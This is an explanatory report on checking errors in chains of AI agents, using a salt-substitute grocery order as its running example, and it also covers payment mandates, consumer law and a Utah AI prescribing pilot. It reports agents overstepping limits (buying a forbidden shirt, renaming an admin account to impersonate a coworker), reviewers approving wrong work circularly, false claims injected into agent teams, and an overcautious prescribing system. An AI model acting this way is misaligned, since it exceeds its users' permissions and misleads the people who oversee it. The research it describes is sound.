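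Song's results look more favourable to mixed pairs. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also couldn't check the records of the same-model reviews against the original output.

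Agreement can be very weak evidence that an answer is right. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared ways of producing a final answer, such as keeping a model's draft or using a reviewer's revision of it. On 48 reports about forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand, two of these procedures gave the same answer 43 times. Recalculating the results from the source data showed that each procedure was right on only eight reports, so they agreed on a wrong answer at least 35 times.

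### What the reviewer can look up

A reviewer with better evidence can catch another agent's mistake even if both run on the same model. In the satellite-image tests described earlier, a copy of the same model rejected some faulty results once it could see how the tool had produced them. In the salt substitute example, what the reviewer can read matters more than which company built the reviewer.

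| What the reviewer reads | What it can discover | What it still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| The recipes | That they call for a salt substitute | That the advice had an exception |
| The health assistant's original message | That the planner dropped the exception | Whether the exception applies to this user |
| The user's original words | A medicine the user mentioned, or that nobody asked for repeat orders | Anything the user left out |
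| The medication list | That the user takes an ACE inhibitor | A prescription too recent to be on the list |

A reviewer that reads only the recipes could still guess that salt substitutes are risky for some people and usefully ask about medicines. But it would be relying on the model's general knowledge, which the planner also had.

Some reviews seem to rest on evidence but rely on the work they are meant to check. In a task from *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and report the fifth. One reviewing model treated the agent's own calculation as correct and approved a wrong answer. Another confirmed only what it could observe, such as the contents of the delivered file, and withheld full approval. In a different task, both models approved a repaired database by comparing it with the agent's own repair. Checking the grocery order against the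 recipes would be circular in the same way.

Extra text doesn't always give a reviewer more evidence. In Song's experiment, showing reviewers the original request barely changed GPT-5.4's score and slightly lowered the scores of two weaker models, though Song didn't test whether the differences were due to chance. The request described what the writer should produce and presumably didn't reveal the planted errors. A medication list, by contrast, contains the one fact needed to judge whether this product is safe.

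### When the reviewer is wrong

An objection helps only if an agent acts on it, and in the failed runs described earlier, agents usually did nothing about evidence of a mistake. But acting on every objection can also make things worse. Bui and Mai had two models review a third model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The third model had answered 786 correctly.

| Reviewer | Right when working alone | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
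|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The two models were equally accurate by themselves, and Haiku repaired slightly more mistakes. But it made the answers worse overall because it overturned so many correct ones. Haiku's correction rate was 46% and its new-error rate was 16%, so by the earlier formula it would have helped only if more than about a quarter of the answers had been wrong to begin with.

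A reviewer that can pause an order but not rewrite it would do less damage when it objects wrongly. The household would get its salt late or have to answer an unnecessary question.

### Tracking claims from agent to agent

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues built a checking layer that sits between agents and controls which messages get through. It splits each message into small claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The record also stores each claim's provenance. The layer then sorts the claims into three groups:

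- Confirmed claims follow from the record and go on to the next agent.
- Contradicted claims conflict with the record. The layer holds the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
- Uncertain claims do neither. The fastest mode passes them on with a warning label, the balanced mode investigates those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strict mode investigates all of them.

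The layer checks a claim by searching a knowledge base and having a language model judge the evidence. After a set number of failed rewrites, it removes contradicted claims and forwards uncertain ones with a high-risk label.

Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into teams of agents in three frameworks and measured how often the final result was free of them. They compared the layer with self-review, in which each agent checks its own message before sending it.

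| Method | Final result free of the false claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Layer, fastest mode | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Layer, balanced mode | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Layer, strict mode | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

The paper reports that the layer prevented the final spread in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average for the fastest mode, which stopped only 58.3% of one kind of attack in one framework.

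The layer's advantage over self-review is also probably much smaller for honest mistakes than for attacks. Two thirds of the test conditions disguised the false claim, for example as company policy or an emergency security patch, and self-review almost always failed against these. But it kept plainly inserted errors out of 73% to 100% of final results, compared with 92% to 100% for the layer. Most plainly inserted errors didn't reach the final result even without a defence. The main exception was MetaGPT on calculation problems, where 46.7% did.

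The layer's ability to hold messages back was essential. When it could detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1% of final results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

The layer might not catch the planner's mistake. The health assistant's advice neither supports nor contradicts "Use salt substitute", so the layer would probably label it uncertain. The fastest mode would pass it on with a warning. The strict mode would investigate, but it would need the user's medication list to reach the right answer. Splitting messages into small claims could even separate the advice from its exception. The layer also has to read every message, which is difficult when the agents belong to different companies.

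### Fixed rules instead of a second opinion

Automated checks have an advantage over people because they don't tire, and the most reliable check may not need a language model. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but a program can apply the same test to every order.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that agents work well in software development because programs can check the results and errors show up quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified person has to judge the work. Shopping involves both kinds of checking, since whether a week of meals suits a family is a matter of judgement, but a program can compare ingredients with a list of medicines.

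A drug-interaction lookup would match potassium chloride with the user's ACE inhibitor and could block the order until someone resolved the problem. The match doesn't depend on detecting anything odd about the recipes, and persuasive wording can't change it. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) describes a related check for agents that solve a puzzle together while each holds different information. Before an agent makes a move, the system tests the move against the rules of the game and the agents' earlier messages.

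A spending cap is simpler still. It would have stopped anyone's agent from buying the $23 million book, whatever the reason for the price, but it would not stop an agent from buying a salt substitute that costs a few dollars.

Fixed tests can also expose some errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If both models mark both claims as true, they share an error, which researchers can detect without knowing the right answer. In the models' text answers, this test exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes. It misses errors when both models consistently choose the wrong claim. For example, a planner and a reviewer that lack information about the medicine could both mark the product as safe and reject the claim that it is dangerous.

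A rule covers only what its author foresaw, and it depends on its data. Suppose 100 households are about to receive a salt substitute that is dangerous with a medicine the user takes, and 90 of them have a complete medication list. A lookup that recognises the ingredient would stop 90 orders. A reviewing agent with the same lists and a 60% chance of noticing the problem would stop 54. In the other ten households, both the database and the language model would miss the danger because the medicine is missing from the list they share, so stopping those orders would require asking the user.

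## Permission, records and who pays for a mistake

Companies have more reason to install a check if they lose money when an order goes wrong. Who loses money depends partly on whether the agent was able to make the purchase, whether the user had allowed it to do so for this task, and whether anyone can prove afterwards what the user had allowed. These three questions are easy to confuse.

### The shirt

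In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The agent buys one anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task the user gave the agent.

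The agent could buy the shirt because it had a standing permission. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets an application access an account without the user's password. Once the user agrees, the application can obtain an access token to send with its requests. The user may have agreed weeks earlier, for a different errand. The retailer can verify that the token is still valid, but it can't see today's instruction not to buy, which only the agent's provider has.

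| Question | Shirt | Salt substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agent buy it? | Yes, with a valid token | Yes, with a saved card |
| Had the user allowed the purchase? | No | Yes, if the household had told the agent to buy what the recipes need |
| Who can prove it? | Only someone who can match the records of three companies | The retailer can prove the purchase, but not why the recipes called for the product |

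### A limit that travels with the request

Luitel proposes that the retailer should receive the limits of the task along with the order. The agent's provider would first turn the user's sentence into rules that other companies' software can apply. For the shirt, the rules might let the agent search for 15 minutes but not buy anything or authorize another agent to buy. The user would approve the rules, and the provider would put them in a record that names the account, the agent and the task. The provider would sign the record digitally so that the retailer could verify who issued it and whether anyone had altered it.

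Every request would carry a random reference number for the task, and each company would record it so that an investigator could match the records later. At checkout, the retailer's system would compare the order with the rules, and a "buy nothing" rule would block the shirt even though the token was valid. If the agent passed part of the job to a second agent, the second agent would have the same reference number and could not exceed the original limits.

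The weakest step is probably translating the user's sentence into rules, which adds another handoff where a condition can get lost. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the user's original words, which would help an investigator but wouldn't stop a mistaken order. The user could stop it when asked to approve it, unless approval fatigue has set in. The scheme also needs the retailer to take part. An agent that operates the user's own browser can look like the user and present no record.

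### What Google's protocol records

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of signed record, called mandates. Each kind can be open, setting limits in advance, or closed, authorising one finalised purchase.

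| Record | Open version | Closed version |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate, for the retailer | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | The exact basket, as the retailer signed it |
| Payment Mandate, for the card and payment companies | Budget, payees, cards, dates and how often the agent may pay | The exact amount, payee and card |

A user who is present sees the finished basket and approves both closed mandates. A user who wants the agent to shop alone approves the open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own digital key. The retailer's software then compares the basket with the limits. Both this comparison and the screen where the user approves a mandate must run on ordinary code, without a language model.

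Both closed mandates include a hash of the basket, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone changed the basket, the codes would no longer match. The retailer and its payment processor also return signed receipts, so in a dispute the parties can reconstruct what the user approved and what each company saw.

AP2 could have prevented the shirt purchase. A user who asked only for a search would not have approved a mandate, and a retailer that required one would have refused the order. AP2 offers no protection if the agent can pay another way, such as with a card saved on the shop's website. It would also have blocked the order for 72 eggs if the user had approved one carton in advance, because the quantities have to match. But the man who received the eggs had checked out the basket himself, so under AP2 he would have signed for all four cartons.

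The documentation doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants, how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how anyone retrieves it. It also doesn't assign losses; its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide who is accountable.

### Would it stop the salt order?

In the salt example, the household has allowed the grocery agent to buy what the recipes need. An open mandate would list the salt substitute by product number and title. The shop, product, quantity and price would all match the mandate at checkout, and the order would go through. The signed records would be evidence that the household had approved the product.

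AP2's records begin with the shopping agent, so they don't include the health assistant's message or the planner's version of it. The standard entry for an acceptable product also has no field for a reason or a condition. An investigator with every mandate and receipt could therefore learn what the household bought without discovering that anything had gone wrong.

AP2 might still have stopped the repeat deliveries. An open Payment Mandate can limit how often the agent pays, for example monthly and at most 12 times. If the household had approved a single purchase, the second order would have failed. The documentation also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandate lasts one hour. These limits would have prevented a year of deliveries but not the first packet. A household that had approved a year of deliveries would have had no protection, although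 AP2's rule for matching products doesn't yet allow one approval to cover several baskets.

Developers can also add new kinds of limits to AP2, such as "no potassium chloride", by defining the data each one needs and how to check it. A retailer with ingredient data could enforce this limit without learning anything about the user's medicines, and a retailer that couldn't check it could ask the user to approve the basket directly. The health assistant's exception would then reach the checkout in a form that the planner couldn't accidentally shorten. But the health assistant, or another agent that can see the medication list, would have to add the limit before the shopping begins, and AP2 doesn't provide for that step.

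### Is the household bound by the order?

In the United States, AI agents acting for two parties can probably form a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, has been adopted by every state except New York, according to the law firm Proskauer's analysis *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Minnesota's version of Section 14, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes as *Minnesota Statutes 325L.14* (2025), the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

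The official comment on section 9 describes a case much like the grocery agent, in which a computer orders goods when it receives certain inventory information. The comment treats the purchase order as the act of the computer's owner. The shirt is a harder case because the user had forbidden the purchase. Proskauer concludes that responsibility seems to fall on the user by default, but it also finds a gap. The comment on section 14 derives the intention behind a contract from the "programming and use of the machine", but one party programs a consumer agent and another uses it.

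Section 10 lets people cancel some mistaken orders. Suppose a shopper types 10 instead of 1 while dealing with a shop's automated system, and the system offers no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper can cancel the order by promptly telling the shop about the error, following reasonable instructions to return or destroy the goods, and not using them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

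This provision covers only an error that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, although Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes it as a general right to cancel an agent's purchase if the user had no chance to correct it. In the salt example, the planner made the error, and in the shirt example the user's own agent did. Under the official comment, any error-detection procedure that the parties have agreed on governs software errors. Otherwise, their contract and the general law of mistake apply. The law of mistake is unlikely to help much with the salt, because the retailer had no reason to know about the medicine.

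Section 10 gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation screen, because a shopper who had a chance to correct the error loses this right to cancel. But the screen only has to offer that chance, so one that shows "salt substitute, $6" could meet the requirement without mentioning potassium.

### Getting the money back

The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lets consumers in the European Union withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so a buyer usually doesn't have to prove a mistake. Article 16 excludes goods that spoil or expire quickly, and sealed goods that are unsuitable for return for health or hygiene reasons once opened. A household could therefore return an unopened packet of salt substitute but probably not an opened one, and it would have no right to return fresh fish.

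The time limit matters more for a repeat order. If the household has one contract for regular deliveries over a set period, the 14 days run from the first delivery. If each delivery is a separate contract, the 14 days restart with each delivery. Either way, the right to return the first packet could easily expire before a blood test shows too much potassium. The buyer also normally pays the return postage, which may cost more than the packet.

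Card protection mostly covers purchases that the cardholder did not authorise. According to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* (October 2026), American rules let people challenge unauthorised charges and certain billing errors, but banks including Bank of America and Capital One warn that users may have to pay if an authorised agent misunderstood them. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares an agent to someone the cardholder has given a card to, and reports that American Express is the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by an AI.

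Downes writes in *I'm a consumer rights expert* that it is not yet clear whether Britain's usual card protections apply to purchases made inside an AI platform. The stronger of them, Section 75, only covers items costing between £100 and £30,000, so it wouldn't apply to a packet of salt substitute. A refund under any of these rules would cover the price of the product but not a stay in hospital.

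### Bills and guidance in 2026

U.S. Senator Mark Warner, Democrat of Virginia, introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It would require the largest online platforms to admit agents that their users choose. Under the Senate discussion draft from June, these agents would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, and keep real-time records that the user can request. An agent would need the user's specific permission to transfer the user's authority to another company's agent, which would then have the same duties.

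The draft's duties fit the grocery agent better than the rest of the chain. They apply to agents that a user authorises to deal with a large platform, so a planner that only writes recipes might fall outside them. The rule on transfers may also not cover the handoff where the exception disappeared, because the planner passes on advice rather than the power to spend.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed the bill as introduced and found that it doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user or how to divide losses between consumers, sellers, platforms and providers. The bill also doesn't cover agents that control a user's browser. Luitel adds that the bill would not expressly require records that connect from one company to the next.

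The bill would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or write the technical standards. NIST had already begun related work. In the February NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent can prove it has authority for a specific action and how to tie that action to a person's approval. They also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, a kind of record that the salt order lacks.

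But the project would start with agents inside organisations, which have more control over the systems their agents use. It excludes outside agents from untrusted sources for now, though Booth and colleagues say a later phase could include individuals' agents. NIST has therefore postponed cases such as a household's grocery agent contacting a shop. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses.

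Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took a firmer line on responsibility in March. Under its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* explains, but the consumer law behind it is.

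The CMA's examples are agents that businesses use with their own customers, for instance to handle refunds or find the cheapest matching deals. A company that supplies a shopping agent to British consumers would presumably owe its users similar care. The guidance doesn't cover a consumer's agent that makes a mistake in another company's shop. Fully autonomous shopping is not readily available in Britain anyway, largely because payment rules require active consent at the point of sale, according to Downes.

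### Who should bear the loss?

For now, companies mostly settle liability among themselves. An interviewee in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) calls it "wide open" and says companies are negotiating it one by one. The official comment on section 10 suggests a way to divide losses. When two parties agree on a procedure for catching errors and one ignores it, the loss falls on the party best placed to avoid the error.

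Whether a company gains from running a check also depends on which losses it has to cover. Suppose that checking ingredients against a user's medicines costs 2 cents per order, and that one order in 1,000 contains a dangerous product. A company that only has to refund a $6 packet expects to lose 0.6 cents per order, so the check isn't worth its cost. If one in 100 of the affected buyers also needs treatment costing $10,000, and the company has to pay for it, the expected loss rises to 10.6 cents, and the check pays for itself if it catches a fifth of the dangerous orders. If four parties share the loss equally, each expects to lose 2.65 cents, and the check would have to catch about three quarters of the dangerous orders to be worth buying for any one party alone.

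The case for leaving the loss with users is that they chose the agent, gave it permission to spend and enjoy the convenience. The user may also be the only one who knows about yesterday's prescription. Users who bear the loss have a reason to limit it, for example by giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, as Kiplinger suggests. But users can't correct errors in handoffs between agents that they never see. In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that existing consumer law assumes a person deliberates at some point in the transaction. A warning on a product page does little good if its only reader is an agent that ignores it.

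Card companies can spread losses over millions of customers and set conditions for every shop that accepts their cards. If they had to pay for agents' mistakes, they would have a reason to demand signed mandates and spending limits, and Visa is already building limits and approval controls for agents. But they would struggle to check ingredients, because AP2's Payment Mandate gives them the amount and the payee but no list of products, partly to protect the buyer's privacy. Full reimbursement might also tempt people who had just changed their minds to blame the agent.

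A retailer knows what is in the product and controls the checkout. Another of Fortune's interviewees expects that it may get the blame regardless of its terms. If it bore the loss, it would have a reason to ask a question before selling potassium chloride to any agent. But the retailer filled a valid order and knew nothing about the medicine, and giving every grocer its customers' medication lists would sacrifice too much privacy to make salt purchases safer. A retailer could also avoid the risk by refusing all outside agents, as Amazon already does for its own reasons.

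The argument for charging the agent's provider is strongest in the shirt case. Of the three companies, only the provider had the instruction not to buy, and its agent bought the shirt anyway. Proskauer found that the companies behind early agent products used their terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products did and to ask users to cover claims against them, though courts may refuse to enforce such terms.

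The salt example involves three agents and possibly three providers. If the grocery agent's provider had to pay, it might make the agent ask about medicines, or it might add approvals that users soon stop reading. The planner's provider could have kept the exception more easily than anyone else could have restored it, but it sells no groceries and may never hear about the order. To recover anything from the planner's provider, the household would need the health assistant's original message and the recipes that the planner wrote from it. AP2 records neither, so the claim would depend on whether two other companies had kept them.

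## Where a human check belongs

A human check is a point at which the chain waits for a person to approve, change or stop it. Other agents and fixed rules can do part of the checking, but only the household can mention a prescription that isn't on any list. People have limited attention, so the timing of checks matters. The simplest policy is to have a person approve every purchase. The check could also come earlier, when the advice first appears, or apply only to risky orders. Or the chain could run without checks, if people can easily undo what it does.

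### Approving every purchase

The German computer magazine c't advises people to always confirm an agent's purchases by hand, set spending limits and never give an agent full access to a bank account. *'Agentic commerce'*, a story in The Star from the news agency dpa, reports this advice and the magazine's worries, such as who is liable if an agent buys the wrong product or falls for a fake shop.

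A human check at payment can catch mistakes by any upstream agent, because payment comes after all the planning. Nobody has to estimate the risk of an order first. Shoppers are also good at spotting anything odd in the basket itself, such as four cartons of eggs or a textbook priced at $23 million.

But approval fatigue makes people miss some visible mistakes, and even an alert shopper can't judge what the basket doesn't show. Under this policy, a household with three baskets a week and 30 items in each would also have to review about 4,700 lines a year, nearly all of them correct. The policy covers only purchases, so an agent could still unlock the patio door without asking.

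### 346 wrong numbers

The most direct evidence for checking earlier comes from *The Hallucination Snowball*, cited above for its survival rates. The researchers built a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent copied figures from a company's filings, which the other agents never saw. The second calculated changes and ratios, the third turned these into a few hundred words of prose, and the fourth looked for inconsistencies.

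After the first agent finished, a program changed two or three of its figures for each of 140 questions, planting 346 errors in total. It moved dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The researchers then ran the rest of the chain in three ways, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
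| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The check was a simple program that compared the numbers in an agent's output with the correct ones. At a handoff, it marked each wrong number and gave the next agent the correct one. The end check ran once, after the fourth agent, and could flag an error but not correct it.

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, and recommends adding a human check at the first handoff before any other.

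### Does the experiment favour early checks?

The comparison with the end check doesn't support that conclusion. Nobody could act on the end check's flags, so the chain produced its reports exactly as it did with no check. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% and the rise in quality from 4.16 to 4.44 must therefore be due to chance.

A check at checkout can block the order, which is all the salt example requires. In another of the paper's experiments, with GPT-4o-mini running the chain, a nearly identical program detected 67.1% of the planted errors in the finished reports. Checking at the end would have looked far more useful if someone had held back every flagged report. But blocking suits a grocery order better than a report, because the report's reader still needs the right number.

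The checks at the handoffs also tended to miss the same errors. The three checks detected 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Together they caught 76.9%, but would have caught about 89% if their misses had been independent. The first check missed about 85 errors, and the other two found only five of them. All three used the same method and the same list of correct figures, so if the program couldn't match a number's format at one handoff, it would often fail to match it at the next.

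No version of the chain had only the first check, so that overlap doesn't show that it was enough. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors, but 70.2% were still in the second agent's output, compared with 92.2% in the unchecked chain. The share fell steeply at the next step, to 24.6%, compared with 65.9% without checks. The agents may have needed to receive a correction twice, or the first correction may have taken effect late.

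The third check's low score is misleading too. It detected 10.7% of all 346 errors, but only 24.6% were still in the text by then, so it found more than two fifths of the remaining errors. The paper counts the other 89.3% as errors the check missed, including those no longer in the text.

Checking became harder along the chain when the checker lacked the right answers. GPT-4o, judging claims only by plausibility, caught 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the final report. Some of that decline may be because errors had dropped out of the text, as 39% did in the main experiment's unchecked chain.

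None of the checkers was a person. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, and the quality scores may partly reflect these omissions. The models that ran the chains date from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents might make corrections more reliably.

The paper recommends checking early because a claim is easiest to verify just before a step that rewrites it. This reason is more convincing than the paper's percentages. In the salt example, the check belongs before the planner writes the recipes.

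### Asking when the advice appears

For a household, an early check could be for the health assistant to ask, before passing on its advice, "Do you take any medicines that raise potassium?" If the answer is yes, the exception applies and the assistant doesn't send the suggestion to the planner.

But most advice never leads to an order. An assistant might also suggest a daily walk, less bread and a smaller coffee, and a person who had to check every suggestion would soon be doing more work than the agents save. An early check also can't catch problems that arise later, such as a wrong quantity that the grocery agent chooses on Friday, or a medicine that a doctor prescribes after the repeat order has begun.

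### Where factories inspect

Operations research, which uses mathematics to plan work such as production and deliveries, has long dealt with a similar problem. A factory makes a product in several steps and can't afford to inspect it after each one. An inspection costs money for every item, including the good ones. It saves money only when it catches a fault that would have caused a loss later. It is therefore worth doing when

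chance of a fault × share of faults caught × loss avoided > cost of the inspection

Suppose a workshop is about to drill 100 metal castings, five of which are cracked, and drilling costs $20 per casting. An inspector who can find every crack charges 50 cents per casting. Inspecting them all before drilling costs $50 and saves the $100 that would be wasted on drilling the cracked ones. Inspecting them after drilling could still keep the cracked parts from customers, but the workshop would already have spent the $100.

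Some steps matter because they hide faults. Paint may cover cracks, so an inspector who waits until after painting will catch fewer of them. Others matter because they cannot be reversed, such as welding the casting into a larger machine. But if the next step is only to move the castings to a shelf, the inspector loses nothing by waiting and can also find any damage from the move.

A factory should therefore inspect late enough to catch as many earlier mistakes as possible, but before any step that is expensive, irreversible or likely to hide a fault. In the salt example, these are three different steps, since the planner's rewrite hides the exception, the checkout spends the money, and eating the product raises the potassium. A person checking before the rewrite can see the exception but doesn't know whether there will be an order, and by the time there is an order to check, the exception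 is missing.

The household doesn't have to choose between them if the agents pass the exception along with the product. The rewrite then no longer hides anything, and the person can wait until there is an order to approve or reject.

### What a check is worth

In an invented example, 4% of orders cause a $200 loss, an average of $8 per order, and the agents make five suggestions for every order. Checking a suggestion takes two minutes, and checking a cart takes one. If the user values their time at 50 cents a minute, checking every suggestion costs $5 per order and checking only the cart costs 50 cents.

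| Check | Cost per order | Share of losses prevented | Average loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every suggestion | $5.00 | 60% | $4.80 | −$0.20 |
| Cart, with product and price | $0.50 | 10% | $0.80 | $0.30 |
| Cart, with the original condition too | $0.50 | 50% | $4.00 | $3.50 |

Checking every suggestion prevents the most harm, but it is the only option that costs more than it saves. The ordinary cart check saves barely more than it costs. Showing the original condition during that check makes it worth $3.20 more, and it still takes one minute.

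The result depends heavily on the number of suggestions per order. With four instead of five, and everything else unchanged, the early check gains $0.80. With only one suggestion, it gains $3.80 and becomes the best of the three. An assistant could get close to that result by asking only about suggestions that have an exception. If one suggestion in five has an exception, and those suggestions cause all the losses, the early check would again cost $1 per order and gain $3.80.

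Doing both checks is harder to justify. With the better cart check in place, the average remaining loss is $4 per order. Also checking all five suggestions would cost $5 and save $2.40, even if it prevented 60% of that loss.

The catch rates are guesses, and a household might reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a stay in hospital. The calculation is still useful for comparing checks, because it includes both the time they take and the mistakes they prevent.

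### Asking only above a risk limit

Most grocery orders can't hurt anyone, so an agent could place these by itself and ask only about the rest. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers at Spotify, sets out three conditions for an agent to act alone. The user's preferences should be explicit, the agent should be able to verify that the result meets them, and a mistake should have minor consequences or be easy to reverse. Reordering the usual printer paper meets all three conditions. For a family's health insurance, the paper recommends that the agent and the person decide together, because the stakes are high and the preferences are only partly explicit.

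A risk limit removes most of the questions, so the household may be more likely to read the rest. If nine orders in ten fall below the limit, a household that places three orders a week answers about 16 questions a year instead of 156.

An order for the salt substitute looks much like an order for printer paper. The recipes specify what to buy, the agent can confirm that it arrived, and it costs about as much as the $6 pack of batteries that Abdollahpouri and colleagues give as an example of low stakes. Only someone who knew about the medicine would rate the order as risky, and the order is dangerous because that information is missing.

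Their paper also suggests returning a decision to a person when the agent's confidence is low. That would help with an unclear request, but as noted earlier, a confidence score wouldn't reveal the missing exception.

A limit could depend on something other than price or confidence. The agent might ask whenever an item contains potassium chloride, or whenever the item came from health advice with an exception that nobody has settled. This produces more unnecessary questions. In the earlier hypothetical group of 1,000 households, 100 had a user who took a medicine that raises potassium. If all 1,000 ordered a salt substitute and spent half a minute on the question, they would spend about eight hours in total, and 900 of the answers would change nothing. That seems reasonable for a single product, but a list of several hundred such products would bring back the long review that the limit was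 supposed to avoid.

### Acting first and undoing later

An agent could also act without asking and let the user reverse anything unwanted. If 96 orders in 100 are fine, the user has to reverse four instead of approving 100. This works well for lights, music and the temperature of an occupied room, where people notice a mistake quickly and can fix it with a second command. It can also work for groceries if the shop holds each order for a few hours before packing it.

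The user has to notice in time, though, and a refund wouldn't undo any harm from the salt substitute.

Undoing an action may also leave its cause in place. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

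A restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Ordinary software can guard against paying twice by giving a repeated request the same reference as the original, so that the receiving system ignores the repeat. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the second version may not match the first.

Some of an agent's effects lie outside its own records. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the location of a file. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

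Ending repeat orders by default is a simple safeguard that doesn't require anyone to notice a mistake. If a household had to renew its order for the salt substitute after each packet, deliveries would stop unless it did so.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah regulators are trying an approach in which human checks become less frequent as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can select only from treatments approved in advance. It doesn't prescribe tablets or cover severe acne.

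The pilot has three stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description, which differs in some details from ASCO AI in Oncology's account.

| Stage | Company's description, in ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | One physician does so |
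| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Physicians review the cases daily |
| After that | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Physicians review a sample weekly |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

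In the pilot, physicians first approve every prescription, then switch to finding mistakes afterwards. This order makes sense for acne creams because a poor choice will usually cause irritation or waste a few weeks, and the patient can stop using the cream. The physicians also know what to look for, which a shopper approving a basket may not.

Meeting the thresholds doesn't rule out rare harms. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6%, both at 95% confidence. In the third stage, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including any particular bad prescription, so the company will probably learn of rare harms mainly from patients who report side effects.

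The target for agreement is also modest. Nolla says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Physicians who see the AI's proposal before deciding may lean towards it, and two good physicians don't always agree with each other. In early data that the State of Utah presented on a pilot by another company, Doctronic, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, which is a more informative comparison. That system was generally overcautious.

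Nolla has another reason to keep checking after the first stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits the company's terms from disclaiming liability for physical harm from the AI's outputs. The terms of the early shopping agents described above tried to disclaim responsibility. The agreement is not a state endorsement, and it can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

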